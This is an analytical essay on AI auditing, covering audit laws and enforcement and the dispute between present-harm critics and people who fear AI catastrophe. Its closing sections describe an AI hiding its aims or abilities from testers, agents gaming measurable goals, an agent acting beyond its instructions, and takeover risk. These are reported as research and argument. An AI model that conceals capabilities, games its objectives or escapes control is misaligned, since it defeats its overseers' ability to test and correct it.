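### Auditing a system with the wrong goal

Ragnedda and Ruiu, who used the American health-cost algorithm as their example, warn that an audit may make a bad policy look respectable. An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, developers turn it into a technical target, and the system passes its tests. The audit then makes the original choice look authoritative to the public. They call this "bias laundering", although they do not suggest that auditors intend it. They want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a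 decision.

Galdon Clavell concedes part of this objection. She writes in her checklist that an audit starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. But the checklist also includes a question about whether the owner compared AI with other options, and Eticas did find that the child-welfare model had the wrong target. The objection is therefore much stronger against tests of outputs than against her method. Still, her method has no power to stop a system whose purpose is wrong. Jennifer Cobbe, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued at the Barcelona conference that even well-intentioned audits cannot fix inherently harmful systems, and that a democratic society should forbid some of them.

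### Audit laws and their enforcement

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She was talking about the developers of the most advanced models, but her point applies at least as well to a welfare office that uses AI.

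A long dispute over Facebook's advertising supports her conclusion. In *Auditer l'IA*, a review of the book *Auditing AI*, Guillaud (2026) recounts ProPublica's 2016 report that Facebook let advertisers target people in discriminatory ways. Facebook repeatedly said it had solved the problem, but outside audits kept finding new evidence of it. In 2022, a settlement with the US Justice Department required Facebook to remove the feature responsible and accept regular independent audits, though it paid only about $115,000. Audits supplied the evidence, but Facebook made these changes because the government sued it. Guillaud concludes that audits are slow and seldom lead to much punishment, but that nobody has found a better tool.

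Galdon-Clavell also told Renaissance Numérique that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already requires organisations to justify automated systems and assess their impact, but that "those things are not being done". This is a problem for her proposal, because authorities that do not enforce the old duties may not enforce a new one. The best reply is that a duty to publish an audit is easier to enforce, because the supplier pays for the audit and anyone can see whether a report exists.

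New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A public register of the tools in use would make missing audits much easier to spot.

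The law also requires less than Galdon-Clavell does. *The argument for holistic AI audits* explains that the auditor compares success rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. An employer could comply fully with a tool that fails to identify good workers, provided it performs equally badly for every group.

The EU's AI Act covers more ground, requiring risk management, data governance and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and welfare. But as passed in 2024, it lets most suppliers of these systems assess their own compliance, the arrangement Galdon-Clavell argues against. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that some organisations using such systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, but that the law only encourages them to involve affected groups "where appropriate".

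Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is now August 2028. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says that the amendment mostly provided more time. Until December 2027, a European welfare office that scores applicants is still mainly subject to the data protection duties that Galdon-Clavell says nobody carries out.

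## Her case against both AI hype and AI catastrophe narratives

Galdon-Clavell wants institutions to check AI more carefully, and she expects benefits from AI that passes those checks. ASU News reports that she sees great potential in systems that can learn, adapt and organise more data than people have time for. Her complaint about hype is mostly that organisations buy AI before working out what they need it for. In a February 2024 interview on Euronews' *The Big Question*, she advised businesses to consider carefully whether AI is the best solution to their problem, and to invest in audits to avoid unfair, biased and inefficient results. For instance, a town council that wants to pay benefits faster might gain more from a shorter application form than from software that scores applicants.

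She also disputes the promises of reliability and continuous improvement made by part of the industry. In *From Audit to Insurance*, Dawson's (2026) interview with her for Armilla, which insures businesses against AI failures, she said that Eticas's audits find systems whose performance "degrades with use". She gave no figures, and Armilla is a business partner of Eticas, so both companies gain when customers worry about reliability. Her claim is plausible for systems that stay in place for years. A hospital's software may get worse as patients and treatments change, even while developers elsewhere release better software every few months.

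### General-purpose models

Most of the audits behind Galdon-Clavell's argument examined predictive systems. In the Context essay, she extends the argument to general-purpose models because, she writes, AI systems, "whether predictive or generative, all function in the same way". She told Dawson that Eticas's early methods carried over easily to generative AI, which produces text or images.

Both kinds of system learn from patterns, but that doesn't show how often a general-purpose model fails. The Latin American child-welfare model used a fixed list of variables, whereas a person using a chatbot can explain a gap in a CV or describe a rare combination of symptoms, and the training data may well include similar cases. Being an outlier is then less of a handicap, at least for people who get the chance to explain themselves, which job applicants don't get when an employer's software screens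 them out.

General-purpose models can also do much more than repeat what is common in their training data. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That score would have won a human contestant a gold medal.

Chatbots still go wrong in more ordinary conversations. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Fragile foundations* (2025) describes a chatbot for people with eating disorders that gave dieting tips, and one at Austria's employment agency that steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT. The Austrian case roughly fits her majority-pattern explanation. The other may too, since dieting tips are an ordinary reply to a question about weight but harmful to these users. Neither case comes with an error rate. One likely reason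 for the contrast with mathematics is that an Olympiad problem includes everything needed to solve it, whereas good advice depends on who is asking, which a chatbot may not know.

An employment agency therefore learns little from the Olympiad result about whether a chatbot will advise its clients well. But the result does make "AI does not work" too broad a claim for 2026. Galdon-Clavell's argument is stronger when she talks about particular uses.

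General-purpose models also fail in ways that older systems do not. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) argues that risks such as hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact, are either absent from systems built for one task or milder and easier to fix in them. For example, VioGén can give a woman the wrong risk level, but it cannot make up a law as a general-purpose model can.

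An auditor cannot check every answer a chatbot might give, so somebody has to decide how many bad ones are acceptable in a given use. Galdon-Clavell told Dawson that for language models in education, Eticas has suggested to clients that the rate of unidentified "harm or drift" must stay below 2%. This is the sort of pass mark her audit checklist lacks, but it is ambiguous. Suppose 500 of a school chatbot's 10,000 weekly conversations go wrong. The limit would allow the school to miss fewer than 10 of them if it means 2% of the failures, or almost 200 if it means 2% of all conversations.

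### What she has said about catastrophe

Galdon-Clavell told Mozilla that bias is "probably the most dangerous technical challenge in AI". Mozilla's summary of her essay calls bias and fairness AI's biggest threats, though often overlooked ones. Taken literally, that ranks them above catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. She does not make that comparison herself. Her essay and her interviews with Mozilla, Dawson and Catalunya Europa do not mention human extinction, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), or the two open letters of spring 2023, one calling for a pause in training the most powerful models and the other describing AI as an extinction risk.

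Galdon-Clavell came closest to calling fear of AI catastrophe a distraction in her interview with Dawson. She said she could not work "at the level of abstract ideas or risks", because an audit needs clear hypotheses and things to measure. She added that there will always be unknown risks and unpredictable dynamics, but "I'll worry about those once we start effectively tackling" the known ones. She was explaining how auditors work, so it is an inference that she sees such fear as a distraction. The order in which she would deal with risks makes that inference reasonable, but an auditor can also leave a risk to other people without thinking it unimportant.

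Galdon-Clavell makes large forecasts of her own. In the Context essay, she writes that AI without safeguards "threatens to wipe out decades of progress" towards fair and democratic societies, and that discrimination has paved the way for authoritarianism before. Audits of individual systems cannot establish such a forecast. Her warning may still be sensible, but then she has no grounds to dismiss other people's warnings merely because they concern a future that nobody can measure yet.

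People who share her priorities use three arguments against catastrophe narratives: AI works too badly to be dangerous, fear of the future draws attention away from present harm, and talk of AI's vast power is good advertising for its makers. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Whether AI is too poor to be dangerous

According to La Marea's *hasta que punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* (2021), Galdon-Clavell said at the 2021 seminar that the complexity humans see in places like courts and schools is "science fiction" for AI. One could extend her remark to catastrophe narratives and argue that a machine that cannot understand a classroom will not take over the world.

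In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his heart is on the AI safety side, explains why present mistakes do not settle whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. He sets out the case for that risk in three premises: it is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at the skills needed to take over the world; developers could do so in the not-too-distant future; and unless they take care over the machine's goals, it may put very different ones ahead of human welfare. All three premises are about future systems, so a list of today's errors cannot refute them. When one critic, Arkoudas, listed reasoning mistakes by GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, Häggström objected that people make such mistakes too. Such lists can also go out of date quickly. The Olympiad result came little more than two years after GPT-4's release.

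A sceptic would do better to challenge the premise about goals, which Häggström concedes is "not literally proven". He supports it with the ideas that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. Error rates in hiring software have no bearing on either idea.

Unreliability does offer some protection, because a long plan has many chances to fail. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot repair a mistake. It completes the plan with probability

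0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the probability of getting all 100 steps right is 0.999^100, or about 90%. An improvement of five percentage points per step removes most of the protection that unreliability provides, and a system that could notice and correct its own mistakes would need a smaller improvement.

A system can also be dangerous because it is unreliable. *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades* (Villarreal, 2026) mentions a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform, by OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. An agent may be skilled enough to attack a company's computers but not reliable enough to stay within its instructions. Galdon-Clavell told Dawson that developers cannot educate AI well and then trust it as they could a person, because it consists of data systems with "embedded drift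 and vulnerabilities". If she is right, there is more reason to worry about giving very capable systems control over anything important.

### Whether fear takes attention from present harm

The complaint about attention is closer to Galdon-Clavell's stated priorities. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist whom Häggström quotes, dismissed catastrophic risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Any money spent on that risk is wasted if she is right. If the risk is real, concern about it may or may not leave less for other problems, and Häggström treats this as an empirical question.

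The total attention paid to AI's dangers can grow. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on these dangers, including 20 about catastrophe. After an alarming letter, they publish 160, including 60 about catastrophe. The number of articles about other dangers has risen from 80 to 100, although their share has fallen.

The spring of 2023 offers a rough test of this complaint, because GPT-4 and the two open letters suddenly brought catastrophic risk into the news. Häggström reports that AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms, appears to have gained substantial attention and resources over the rest of that year. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023), in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of work on AI ethics problems. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement,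 and in November ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on present harms. The British government's AI summit, also in November, fits the complaint better, since three of its four discussions of risk were related to catastrophe.

None of this isolates the effect of fear, because ChatGPT was making people more interested in every aspect of AI at the time, and attention may work differently in 2026. But the evidence does not clearly show that one concern displaced the other. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) points out that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but the figure does not show that any of that money would otherwise have paid for audits of welfare software. Displacement is easiest to imagine inside one office with a fixed budget, where an inspector who spends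 the year on the most powerful models cannot also spend it on risk scores.

People can also take more than one concern seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias, but in the same remark, which Häggström quotes, he says that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

### Whether talk of vast power is advertising

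The headline of Villarreal's article begins, in translation, "Distraction, marketing and zero responsibilities". "Marketing" refers to the idea that when a company warns that its product might overpower humanity, it is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Loi and colleagues add that catastrophic risk is a convenient worry for a company, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter. In the meantime, the company can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid answering for the harm it does now.

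The advertising argument may well explain why some companies talk as they do, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true. Eticas also gains when people distrust AI, and readers still have to judge its audits on the evidence. The argument is especially weak against the people who asked for a pause in 2023, because stopping work on the most powerful models would have cost their developers a lot of money.

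### AlgorithmWatch's objection and Christiano's warning

The view in Loi and colleagues' paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, is similar to Galdon-Clavell's but more careful. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of policy.

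Much of the paper is about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by the immense number of people who might otherwise live, and the result outweighs any present harm. Loi and colleagues reply that such probabilities come from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, not from measurement, as with how often a coin lands heads. They also argue that the calculations leave out rights and dignity, which can't be expressed as quantities.

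These are fair criticisms of longtermism, but people can worry about extinction without being longtermists. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. And if experts' guesses are worth little, they cannot show that the chance is negligible either.

Loi and colleagues are more persuasive about institutions. They suggest that human rights violations can erode democracy, that eroded democracies may fail to coordinate, and that countries that cannot coordinate will be unable to deal with existential threats. They admit the argument needs empirical research. Still, it gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to want the audits Galdon-Clavell wants, because a government that cannot tell whether its welfare software works is poorly equipped to judge a far more capable model.

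Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, gave a much starker warning in *My views on "doom"* (2023), where he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. If he is even roughly right, the danger is too large to leave until the known problems are dealt with. But his figure is a personal judgement of the kind that Loi and colleagues distrust, and nobody can check it against past records the way Dribia Data Research checked RisCanvi's scores.

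One of his reasons for worry resembles the criticism that a predictive system can be trained to predict the wrong thing. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that training makes AI good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure, which may differ from what they actually want. The child-welfare model had a similar fault, but it could only produce misleading scores. A capable agent can find new ways to raise its own score, and a more capable one will find more, so this kind of failure can become more dangerous as AI improves.

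### Testing before and after release

Both sides want outsiders to test AI. The 2023 letter calling for a pause also called for safety protocols that independent experts would audit. Galdon-Clavell told Dawson that work on a model before release is "good and necessary. But not sufficient", just as a good engine does not guarantee a safe car. In the interview with Catalunya Europa, she compared AI to a new medicine, which needs control during development, in trials before sale and after it goes on sale. Some of the apparent disagreement between the sides comes from vocabulary. Mozilla calls her a pioneer in "AI safety", a term that Häggström uses mainly for work on existential risk.

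They differ more over how much can wait until after release. Galdon-Clavell focuses on measuring a system's effects once it is in use. She told Catalunya Europa that people often do not know what they need to do during development until a system reaches society, and that some of the risks they prepare for turn out not to be real. Her approach makes sense for a hiring tool, which an employer can correct or withdraw, but it does not help with a system that has escaped human control, because nobody could withdraw it.

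Häggström describes the possibility that an AI with its own aims would hide them, or hide its abilities, until it was strong enough to act on them. Safety researchers testing it beforehand would then face a version of the problem Galdon-Clavell finds in ordinary software, where a system can behave differently in use than in tests. Auditors can check a hiring tool by looking up whom employers went on to shortlist, but with a model that might conceal what it can do, they would first need a way to detect the concealment.
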